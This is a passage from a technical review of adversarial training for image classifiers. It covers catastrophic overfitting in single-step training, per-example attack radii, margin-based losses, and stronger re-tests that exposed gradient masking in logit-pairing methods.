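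Their own explanation is that the loss stops being linear inside the ball. They measure this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an example and the gradient at a random point in its ball. When alignment is 1, the gradient points the same way throughout the ball and FGSM finds the worst point. In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, while PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The same collapse happened in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Their fix, GradAlign, penalizes low alignment. It prevented collapse even at a radius of 32/255 but made training about three times slower.

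Kim and colleagues reply that GradAlign may work because a straighter loss surface leaves less room for distortion. Both quantities change in the same epoch, so finding out which changes first requires a finer timeline. Pan compared the FGSM and PGD directions every 50 batches and found that they drifted apart over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, report an FGSM run in which PGD accuracy dropped to zero between batches 140 and 392. During that time, steps of every length in the FGSM direction had become about equally harmless. Shorter steps started to cause more errors than the full step only later, as a new boundary formed along the path. In these runs, the attack direction failed before the boundary became distorted. The evidence is thin, since the two timelines come from different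 experiments and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's covers a single run without a random start.

Training with a different single-step attack shows more clearly that catastrophic overfitting does not require a distorted boundary. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained with one iteration of DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest boundary is and steps just past it, so the step length varies from image to image. PGD accuracy still collapsed, but slowly, falling from about epoch 36 and reaching zero around epoch 65. No new boundary appeared along the step, and longer steps always caused more errors than shorter ones. Instead, DeepFool's steps became too short to be useful for training.

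Low distortion does not prove robustness either. In the 2020 preprint of their paper, Kim and colleagues report that GradAlign collapsed on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs. Distortion later fell to 0% while PGD accuracy stayed near zero. By the end of training, the network had only 3.8% accuracy under FGSM, so very few images were still classified correctly at both ends, as the distortion measure requires. The published version omits this result, which may not be typical. In Pan's list, GradAlign scores 17.87% on Tiny ImageNet and the method of Kim and colleagues scores 11.94%, though selecting the best checkpoint could hide a later collapse.

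### A loop between the network and its attack

Lin, Yu and Liu (2023), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, propose a feedback loop that connects these observations. They call an adversarial example abnormal if the FGSM step lowers its loss instead of raising it. They propose that training on these useless points distorts the network further, which produces more of them. In their run at 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed before the collapse. The number grew 19-fold in the epoch when robustness disappeared and peaked one epoch later at 66 times the earlier level. Removing the abnormal examples from training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. This supports the idea that the loop speeds up the collapse, but it doesn't show what starts the loop.

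The training data may contribute to collapse. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) gave each image a simple pattern that identified its class. Networks trained on these images collapsed at smaller radii than usual, which suggests that networks collapse more readily when an easy but fragile feature is available. Because the experiment changed the data, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features it had used for several classes at once, but this loss could be a result of the collapse rather than a cause. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, and prevents it at 8/255 by adapting the norm of the attack.

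Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage occurs. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the early layers changed first and most. The paper attributes FGSM accuracy after the collapse to shortcuts that depend on large weights in those layers. Removing the largest 10% of these weights cut FGSM accuracy by 22 points but raised PGD accuracy only to 2.65%. The shortcuts therefore explain much of the false success against FGSM, but removing them does not restore robustness.

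Pan found that eight convolutions in the last two stages accounted for 58% of the squared change in the weights. But those stages hold more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, so this does not show that late layers changed more relative to their size. Restoring the most-changed fifth of the layers to their earlier values raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

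Pan's main experiment measures how little the single-step training loss changes as the network collapses. A running average of the weights stayed robust while the current weights collapsed. Pan interpolated linearly from the average to the current weights and recomputed the attack at each point. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% on the paths that ended in a collapsed network. Training therefore had almost no gradient that would have pushed the weights back toward the robust average.

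Pan describes the movement as a drift caused by random noise in the gradients. Noise alone can't explain the drift in plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually drifts too, which Pan attributes to a persistent bias. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled during the collapse, so the collapsed network probably has the lower training loss at some point.

The experiment led to a simple fix, which resets the weights to their running average whenever validation robustness drops by more than eight points. Pan combined it with a loss that also compares outputs on unaltered and altered images. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. With the reset, AutoAttack accuracy averaged 50.45%, about the same as the 50.49% from PGD training with averaged weights. The reset was not enough to fix plain FGSM training.

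The single-step loss allows the collapse because it hardly changes when errors appear at points it doesn't check. The collapse seems to start because the attack stops finding high-loss points. If so, the distorted boundary that Kim and colleagues discovered is a common form of the damage, not its general cause.

### Shorter steps and smaller balls

Collapse depends heavily on step length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with FGSM steps of different lengths and tested them with PGD at 8/255.

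| FGSM step in training | Unaltered images | PGD at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/255 | 93.21% | 20.13% |
| 2/255 | 92.22% | 29.64% |
| 3/255 | 90.71% | 33.36% |
| 4/255 | 89.67% | 35.16% |
| 5/255 | 88.22% | 36.38% |
| 6/255 | 91.91% | 0.11% |
| 7/255 | 90.27% | 0.03% |
| 8/255 | 89.78% | 0.00% |

Up to 5/255, training with a longer step makes the network somewhat more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. At 6/255 the robustness is gone and accuracy on unaltered images jumps back up. Even steps of 1/255 gave a network with 20.13% accuracy at a distance of 8/255, where the ordinary CIFAR-10 network has none.

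The threshold depends on how the network is trained, not only on the dataset. With their shorter schedule and early stopping, Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 45.35% from steps of 7/255, about the same as the 45.60% from full-length training with a random start. They conclude that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the average change, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that the direction of the change matters too. When they stretched random-start changes back to the full FGSM length, training at 8/255 still did not collapse if the original gradient step was at most 0.75ε.

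Adding more noise helps further. *Make Some Noise* (2022) used larger random starts and avoided collapse even at 24/255, although robust accuracy there was only 15.3%. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the usual random start but let the final point leave the ball, which raised PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 43.57% to 47.56%. These methods still check a single point per training step.

At small radii, FGSM training is often good enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or at the benchmark radius of 4/255. Starting from a pre-trained network may also help. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), FGSM fine-tuning of a pre-trained transformer was stable up to at least 12/255, whereas a ResNet-50 trained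 from scratch on the same images collapsed at 8/255. The architectures also differ, so pre-training may not be the only reason.

### When a shorter step does more damage

After the collapse in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's FGSM run, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step, or 1.6/255, and rose again at larger steps. A smaller change therefore caused more errors than a larger one, which seems to contradict the rule that robust accuracy can only stay level or fall as the radius grows.

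The rule is about the worst point anywhere in the ball, but this finding is about only one point on one path. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.25 from 1 lands on 0.75, where the classifier is wrong, and a step of 0.5 lands on 0.5, where it is right. But the ball of radius 0.5 also contains 0.75, so the classifier fails at both radii, and an attack that searches the larger ball properly will find the error. Likewise, a collapsed network is never more robust at 8/255 than at 1.6/255, and only appears to be when it is tested with an attack that always takes the full step.

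The finding also shows that many of the new errors lie close to the examples. Robust accuracy at 1.6/255 can't be higher than accuracy at the FGSM point for that radius, and there may be even closer errors in other directions. Wong and colleagues' PGD attacks on a collapsed network also tended to stop well inside the ball.

The result tables of Kim and colleagues and of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli don't show how much worst-case accuracy such a network keeps at 1/255 or below. They give PGD accuracy only at 8/255 and above, and a network that scores 0% there could have almost any accuracy at 1/255. Measuring it would take a strong attack at each radius, because a weak attack could easily make a collapsed network look robust at small radii. During the collapse that Pan tracked, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was breaking the network.

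### Small boxes that work

Certified training shows that a loss can cover a tiny part of the ball and still work well. It aims to produce a network for which a verifier can prove that the ball around an example contains no errors. A common method, interval bound propagation, starts with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, computes limits for every neuron layer by layer, and arrives at an upper bound on the loss anywhere in that box of inputs. The calculation ignores most of the dependence between neurons, so the bound gets looser with every layer. Training against this bound greatly reduces accuracy when the box is large.

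Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, reduce the looseness with a method called SABR. An attack finds a damaging point in the ball. SABR then places a small box around that point, inside the ball, and trains on the upper bound for that box alone. For a CIFAR-10 image, a box a tenth as wide as the ball fills one part in 10^3072 of the ball's volume. Yet on CIFAR-10, SABR achieved higher certified accuracy than interval training on the whole ball, and higher accuracy on unaltered images. The gain in certified accuracy was large at radius 2/255 and slight at 8/255.

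SABR differs from single-step training in two ways that probably explain this. Its attack takes several steps, so the box tends to stay near the errors as the network changes. The bound also holds for every point in the box, so the network can't lower the loss by being right at one point and wrong just beside it. Training doesn't check the rest of the ball, so a separate verifier has to examine the whole ball afterwards.

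## Training experiments with a different radius for each example

Adversarial training normally uses one radius for the whole dataset, but some pairs of examples may be too close together for any model to classify both balls of that radius correctly. Suppose the largest pixel difference between a photograph of a bird and one of a deer is 12/255. The image halfway between them is 6/255 from each, so it lies in both balls of radius 8/255, and any class a model gives it is wrong for at least one of them. A model can be right on both balls if each has radius 6/255, or if the bird's is 8/255 and the deer's is 4/255, provided a tie where the balls touch counts as correct. Several training methods therefore give each example its own radius, which means accepting some errors inside the benchmark ball.

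### How often the balls overlap

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that such conflicts are the main reason adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. They give the example of a CIFAR-10 bird image whose ball of radius 8/255 contains images of deer. These deer images are not in the training set, but similar ones could appear in testing.

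Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that examples of different classes in four image datasets are more than twice the usual attack radius ε apart. The balls of radius ε around examples of different classes therefore don't overlap. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest image in the dataset is right at every point in these balls, because a point within ε of one image is more than ε from every image of another class.

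Both could be right, since a finite dataset can be well separated even if the possible images are not. But robust accuracy on a benchmark depends only on the balls around test images. If those don't overlap, overlap can't explain why the average CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of only 53.44%. The nearest-image classifier needs the test images and their labels, however, so it only shows that a robust classifier exists. A network may be unable to represent such a classifier, or to learn one from the training images alone, and a smaller radius for the hardest examples might also help in those cases.

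### Radii that follow the network's mistakes

Balaji and colleagues' instance-adaptive training stores a radius for every training image and updates it once per epoch. On CIFAR-10 it starts with about ten epochs at a common radius, because an untrained network gets almost everything wrong and all the radii would shrink at once. After that, PGD attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius. If the network still answers correctly, the radius grows by a fixed step. If not, PGD attacks again at the current radius. The radius stays the same if the network withstands this second attack and shrinks by a step if it doesn't. A running average smooths the changes. Images that the network misclassifies without any attack go into training unaltered.

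The rule gives an image a smaller radius after any error, whether the image really borders on another class or the network just hasn't learned it yet. In the second case, the smaller radius reduces the pressure to learn the image. The images that ended up with small radii often looked ambiguous to people, which suggests the rule picks up some real ambiguity.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 87.26% accuracy on unaltered images and 41.16% under 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255. Training with a fixed radius of 8/255 gave 83.20% and 42.36%. Both differences were larger on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 8.8 points on unaltered images and a loss of 2.8 points under attack.

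Training with a smaller fixed radius also improves accuracy, so it is fairer to compare instance-adaptive training with the whole range of fixed radii. Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and instance-adaptive training gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness to attacks of radius 8/255 than any of them. When they varied the attack radius, instance-adaptive training did slightly worse than a fixed training radius of 2/255 against small attacks and better against larger ones. A small fixed radius would therefore have been slightly better for someone who cares only about robustness at small radii.

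The ImageNet results show the exchange most clearly. Both networks are ResNet-50s.

| Training radius | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at 16/255 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
| Per example | 62.71% | 61.52% | 54.63% | 39.90% | 22.72% |

The per-example network is more than ten points ahead of the fixed-radius network at 4/255 and thirteen points behind at 16/255. By linear interpolation, they are equal at about 10/255. These results are limited evidence about robustness at 4/255, ImageNet's benchmark radius, for two reasons. The attacks had to reach one randomly chosen wrong class, which is much harder than reaching any wrong class, so all the figures overstate robustness. The fixed-radius network was also trained at four times the benchmark radius. Without a network trained at a fixed 4/255, the table can't show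 whether the advantage there comes from giving each example its own radius or from using smaller radii.

### Pushing from the nearest error

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) proposed max-margin training (MMA) in *MMA Training*. MMA sets each example's radius to its current input margin, so the training point is the nearest point that the model gets wrong, which they call the shortest successful perturbation.

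On the line, the plus example is at 1 and the score is f(x) = a(x − x*), with the boundary x* at 0.6. The nearest error is at 0.6, where the score is zero for any slope a. A steeper slope would lower the loss at the example itself, but it doesn't change the loss at 0.6, which falls only if the boundary moves away from the example.

A fixed radius doesn't have this property. With ε = 0.5, adversarial training computes the loss at 0.5, which is on the wrong side of the boundary. If a is 10, the score there is −1. Changing a to 4 and x* to 0.7 raises the score to −0.8, which lowers the loss. But it also shrinks the input margin from 0.4 to 0.3.

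Ding and colleagues prove the general version. If the nearest error is unique and the loss and the norm are smooth near it, the parameter change that lowers the loss at that error fastest also increases the input margin fastest. For ReLU networks, they prove only that some parameter change both lowers the loss at that point and increases the margin. They also show that fixed-radius training raises a lower bound on the margin when the radius is smaller than the margin. When the radius is larger, it raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself need not grow.

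In practice, nobody can find the nearest error of a deep network exactly, so MMA runs PGD at an initial radius and then searches along the direction PGD found for the point where the prediction changes. It excludes examples whose margin exceeds a cap, d_max, from this part of the loss, and uses misclassified examples unaltered. The ordinary loss on unaltered examples gets a third of the weight, because without it the loss surface became so flat that PGD worked badly.

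Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images during training. After training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, a tenth of the benchmark radius. After MMA training with a cap of 3.0, 20.4% did. Training at the fixed radius pushed some margins beyond 2.5 but left many others near zero throughout. This is direct evidence that too large a training radius can hurt robustness at very small radii. However, 2.5 is five times the benchmark radius, and a more ordinary choice would probably have left fewer images with margins near zero.

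The ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 cover several radii. The evaluation ran PGD from ten random starts on each of 32 models, and counted an image as robust only if none of the 320 resulting perturbations made the network misclassify it.

| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% |
| Fixed 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% |
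| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% |

A badly chosen cap harms MMA much less than a badly chosen radius harms ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary training with a fixed radius of 24/255 failed completely, reaching only 10.90% accuracy, about the level of guessing. But MMA offers little advantage at small radii. On unaltered images, MMA with the lowest cap is 3.5 points more accurate than training with a fixed radius of 8/255. Its lead shrinks to 0.2 points at a test radius of 4/255, and it is 3 points behind at 8/255. With the highest cap, MMA is behind at 4/255 and ahead from 8/255 upwards.

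The objective helps to explain this. It is the average margin, with margins above the cap counted as equal to it, and this equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy from radius zero to the cap. Raising one example's margin from 0 to 2/255 therefore adds no more to the objective than raising another's from 20/255 to 22/255. With a high cap, most of the area is at large radii. (MMA's actual loss is a cross-entropy surrogate, so it follows this objective only approximately.) Even on that measure, TRADES with a single radius did better, with an average accuracy of 30.46% over unaltered images and eight radii up to 32/255, against 29.39% for the best MMA network.

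### Stopping at the class boundary

Sensible adversarial training is based on the idea that a change is unfair if it turns the image into one that really belongs to another class. Kim and Wang (2022), in *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, define a sensible adversarial example as the worst point in the ball that the Bayes classifier still assigns to the correct class. If the Bayes classifier gets the original example wrong, the attack does not change it. Kim and Wang prove that the Bayes classifier minimises the robust error under this definition, so this kind of robustness does not require giving up accuracy. They also prove that no classifier is more robust in the ordinary sense than the Bayes classifier on examples more than ε from the Bayes boundary.

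We can calculate what this gives up in one of their examples. Minus examples are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 on a line, and plus examples from 0.5 to 1. Suppose 90% of examples are plus and ε is 0.1. The Bayes boundary is at 0.5 and makes no errors on unaltered examples, but 20% of examples lie within 0.1 of it. Ordinary adversarial training moves the boundary to 0.4. This misclassifies the 2% of examples that are minus and lie between 0.4 and 0.5, but lowers robust error at 0.1 from 20% to 4%.

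At a radius r smaller than the training radius, the Bayes boundary has a robust error of 2r and the shifted boundary has 0.02 + 0.2r. These are equal at r = 0.011, so the Bayes boundary is better only below about a ninth of the training radius. This range is wider when the classes are closer to equal in size. If 60% of examples are plus, it extends to two thirds of the training radius.

If the classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues found, this trade never arises, because sensible and ordinary adversarial training share a solution that is robust on every example. Kim and Wang agree that changes of true class don't explain the loss of accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They suggest instead that the networks are too small for the task. Their illustration has plus clusters centred at (1, 7) and (1, −7) and a minus cluster at (−1, 0), which a bent boundary can separate robustly at radius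 1.6 but a straight line can't. When they trained a linear classifier at that radius, its boundary kept jumping between two positions under ordinary adversarial training, while under sensible training it settled near the vertical line x = 0. Almost every example fails there at radius 1.6, but over 99% would withstand any change at radius 0.5, since the cluster centres are 1 from that line and the clusters have a standard deviation of only 0.2.

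The Bayes classifier is unknown in practice, so the algorithm uses the network in its place. It runs PGD and tracks the network's confidence in the correct class. When the confidence falls below a threshold c, usually between 0.5 and 1, the algorithm goes back one step and trains on that earlier point. An example that starts below the threshold is left unaltered. The attack therefore stops at the network's own boundary or just before it. If that boundary is wrongly close to the example, training does not penalize some errors that the Bayes classifier would not make.

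In CIFAR-10 tests, sensible training reached 90.96% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.14% under 100-step PGD at 8/255. TRADES reached 84.92% and 55.40%, and Kim and Wang's reproduction of instance-adaptive training reached 89.55% and 50.04%.

### What stronger attacks found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on MMA and on an earlier sensible model from 2020. The table compares the robust accuracies reported in the original papers with those Croce and Hein measured. All rows are for CIFAR-10, and TRADES uses a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255.

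| Training | Norm and radius | Unaltered | Claimed | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 84.92% | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| Sensible, 2020 model | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| MMA | ℓ2, 0.5 | 88.02% | 66.18% | 66.09% |

The sensible model lost 23 points of accuracy. The part of AutoAttack that maximises cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 56.64%, close to the original claim, while the part that targets each wrong class with a loss based on score differences lowered it to 35.93%. The same two attacks left MMA at 50.12% and 41.74%, but the gap was small for Mądry and colleagues' network, at 44.75% and 44.28%. Maximising cross-entropy was evidently a poor way to find the nearest errors of the two networks that had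 trained on points near their own boundaries. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack on 100 images and found none, but neither that check nor 320 PGD perturbations per image made up for attacking with the wrong loss. For the ℓ2 norm, by contrast, the original MMA figure was almost exactly right.

The MMA network is now less accurate than Mądry and colleagues' network both on unaltered images and at 8/255, though it is also smaller. The sensible model, which shares Mądry's architecture, is 4.4 points more accurate on unaltered images and 9.8 points less accurate at 8/255. If both models' accuracy fell linearly with the radius, the sensible model would stay ahead up to about 2.5/255. Ding and colleagues' figures for fixed-radius training do fall nearly linearly up to 8/255, but a model whose training tolerates near errors could lose more of its accuracy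 at the smallest radii. Croce and Hein did not re-test either method at smaller radii, and their tests did not include instance-adaptive training.

### Margins larger than they need to be

The methods above reduce the demands on examples near the boundary. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) instead attribute the accuracy loss to excessive margins. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, they found that adversarial training makes margins larger than robustness requires along certain adversarial directions. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) adds that more examples have excessive margins as the training radius grows, and that the problem is worst for examples near the boundary.

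Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds wrongly labelled examples to the training data to keep the boundary from moving too far from the original examples. On the line, if the training radius is 0.3, the ball around the plus example at 1 reaches down to 0.7. An extra point at 0.4 with the label minus would keep the boundary between 0.4 and 0.7. The example at 1 loses any robustness beyond 0.6 but keeps all of it up to 0.3, and minus examples between 0 and 0.4 are now classified correctly. In principle, shrinking excessive margins reduces robustness only at radii larger than the training radius.

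Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without reducing robustness, but later figures for CIFAR-100 suggest a small loss of robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list HAT with a ResNet-18 at 59.19% on unaltered images and 23.75% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.56% and 25.02% for their own run of ordinary adversarial training. MMA, at 60.60% and 18.40%, gained slightly more accuracy but lost much more robustness. These figures come from different training set-ups, so differences of about a point may not mean much.

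### Penalising small margins without an attack

A loss could also penalise small input margins directly, since training on unaltered images seems to leave margins smaller than they could be. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, give evidence that standard training increases the smallest margin but decreases the average one, and they propose a penalty to raise the average.

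The large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues penalises an example in proportion to how far its estimated margin, the score difference divided by the size of its gradient, falls short of a target. Differentiating the gradient again would take a lot of computation, so training treats the divisor as a constant when it updates the parameters. An update can then appear to increase the margin by scaling up the scores without moving the boundary, which the division was meant to prevent. On the line, with a slope of 10 and a boundary at 0.6, the example at 1 has a score of 4 and an estimated margin of 4/10, or 0.4. Doubling the slope without moving the boundary raises the score to 8. With the divisor frozen at 10, the estimate doubles to 0.8. At the next step the divisor becomes 20 and the estimate returns to 0.4.

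Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared this loss with DyART, a later method from Xu and colleagues. DyART finds a nearby boundary point with the FAB attack and, like MMA, calculates how the margin actually changes with the parameters. It also gives more weight to smaller margins. Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 8/255, both with AutoAttack's cross-entropy PGD alone and with the full AutoAttack.

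| Training loss | Unaltered | PGD version alone | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss, improved | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The improved version starts with a period of standard training, penalises small margins more steeply and gives the penalty 40 times as much weight. Its 49.26% accuracy would look competitive in a paper that used only the one attack. Replacing the simple estimate with FAB's more accurate margins left AutoAttack accuracy at zero. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeds because its gradient of the margin is accurate, which is consistent with the example on the line.

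DyART's robustness came with a 16-point drop in accuracy on unaltered images. Its result is well below the leaderboard average, although Brooks and colleagues left out the extra training data and weight averaging that Xu and colleagues had used. The zeros apply only to a radius of 8/255, so the large-margin loss may still help at smaller radii.

### Examples that are already next to the boundary

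The newest of these experiments suggests that the training radius for the hardest examples has little effect on robustness at the benchmark radius. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and identified the correctly classified images whose predicted label an attack could change within 0.8/255. Reducing the training radius for only those images, to 0.8/255 or to zero, had almost no effect on robustness, and a suitable small radius improved accuracy on unaltered images. Making the same reduction for all the other images badly damaged robustness.

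That result is less surprising than Wang and colleagues suggest. An image with an error within 0.8/255 also fails at 8/255 unless training pushes the boundary at least ten times further away, so most of these images count as failures at 8/255 under either treatment. They would matter a great deal at 1/255, because they are the first to fail there. Training them at 0.8/255 might even work better than training them at a larger radius where they can't be made robust, but a test at 8/255 can't detect that benefit.

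Wang and colleagues used the finding in a method that combines a reduced radius for these images with a penalty that encourages consistent predictions across altered copies of an image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 82.92% to 83.69% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%. Accuracy can therefore rise without reducing robustness at 8/255, though the penalty may account for much of the improvement. A version with averaged weights and other refinements, on a similar network, reached 82.76% and 51.65%. On that network, fixed-radius adversarial training with averaged weights reached 83.50% and 49.89%, and MMA reached 85.50% and 37.20%. MMA was thus two points more accurate than fixed-radius training on unaltered images, but almost thirteen points less accurate under attack at 8/255.

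## Re-tests of losses that reward agreement between outputs

Most methods that use a different radius for each example still train the network to give the correct label at the altered points. Another family of losses rewards only agreement, meaning that the network's output at an altered image is close to its output at the original. Two outputs can be close and still fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so agreement may not protect the label. When researchers attacked networks trained this way more thoroughly, some lost nearly all their robustness and others kept most of it.

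### Adversarial logit pairing

A network's logits are the class scores it computes before converting them into probabilities. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed penalising the distance between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial copy. They argued that adversarial training teaches a network to give both images the same label, but not that the copy resembles its original more than it resembles other images of that class. On ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, they reported 27.9% robust accuracy for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of original and adversarial images. On MNIST and SVHN, pairing gained only about three points.

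Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, write the loss as

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ · D(f(θ, x), f(θ, x + δ*)) ]

where f gives the logits, D is a distance, λ is the weight of the penalty, and δ* is the change within the ball that raises the classification loss L most. They name two departures from adversarial training. ALP applies the classification loss to the unaltered image, while adversarial training applies it to the altered one. And in practice Kannan and colleagues trained with a targeted attack, which picks a wrong class and pushes the image towards it, instead of looking for whatever change does the most harm.

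The predicted label can change even when the penalty is small. Suppose there are two classes, the first is correct, and the logits move from (0.2, 0) at the image to (0.09, 0.11) at the altered copy. The prediction changes, but the squared distance between the logits is only 0.024. Logits this small also give a high classification loss on the unaltered image, about 0.60, compared with 0.69 for assigning the two classes equal probabilities.

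Larger logits lower the classification loss but make a flip cost more. If the correct logit leads by m, reaching a tie takes a squared distance of at least m²/2, so an example with a tie or an error in its ball has a total loss of at least

ln(1 + exp(−m)) + λ · m²/2

At λ = 0.5, this loss is lowest at m ≈ 0.67, where it equals 0.53. The adversarial training loss on the same example is at least 0.69. Both losses can approach zero on a robust example, so minimizing the ALP loss still favors robustness if the search finds the worst point. If the search is imperfect, a network can also lower the penalty by making the attack stop at a harmless point.

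### The re-test on ImageNet

Engstrom and colleagues re-tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Using the evaluation code that came with the model, they lowered its accuracy significantly by raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. Their own version of PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy at 16/255 to 0.6% under targeted attack, and the network predicted the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Accuracy was 0.1% under untargeted attack. The strongest attacks in the original ImageNet evaluation had taken ten steps.

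The 27.9% and 0.6% figures come from different models. Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that they had not released the models behind the published figures. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) adds that the re-tested model had learned its labels from unaltered images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to training on half unaltered and half adversarial images. The re-test therefore refutes the robustness claim for the released model but leaves the published figure unconfirmed, with only weak support from a ten-step attack.

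The re-test also provides little evidence about small radii. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the ALP network and an ordinarily trained baseline at radii from zero to 16/255. Both networks had roughly 0% accuracy at 16/255, which is four times the ImageNet benchmark radius, but two networks with similar accuracy at that radius could still differ at 1/255.

Their plots of the loss close to the images show that, around some of them, pairing had made the loss lower and bumpier than in the baseline. Attacks on the ALP network took more steps to converge but still succeeded. A short attack could therefore make this network look more robust than it is, even at a small radius.

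### Real robustness and masked gradients

A bumpy loss surface can mask gradients, because an attack climbs the nearest bump and stops there. Mosbach and colleagues looked for masking in ALP and in two methods that need less compute, which Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside it. Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither method runs an attack during training, although both add random noise to the images.

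The table compares a default PGD attack with the strongest one that Mosbach and colleagues ran. On MNIST (radius 0.3), the default took 40 steps from one starting point, and the strongest took 200 larger steps from each of 10,000 random starting points. On CIFAR-10 (radius 16/255), the default took 10 steps from one starting point, and the strongest took 400 steps from each of 100 starting points.

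| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, labels on unaltered images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial, half the images altered | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Adversarial, all images altered | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
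| Adversarial, all images altered, with ALP | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing's robustness on CIFAR-10 is almost entirely due to gradient masking, although it looks better than adversarial training under the default attack. With ten classes, an attack has certainly succeeded once the loss exceeds ln 10, about 2.3, because the correct class then has a probability below 10% and some other class has a higher one. For some digits, PGD reached that loss only from a few favourable starting points.

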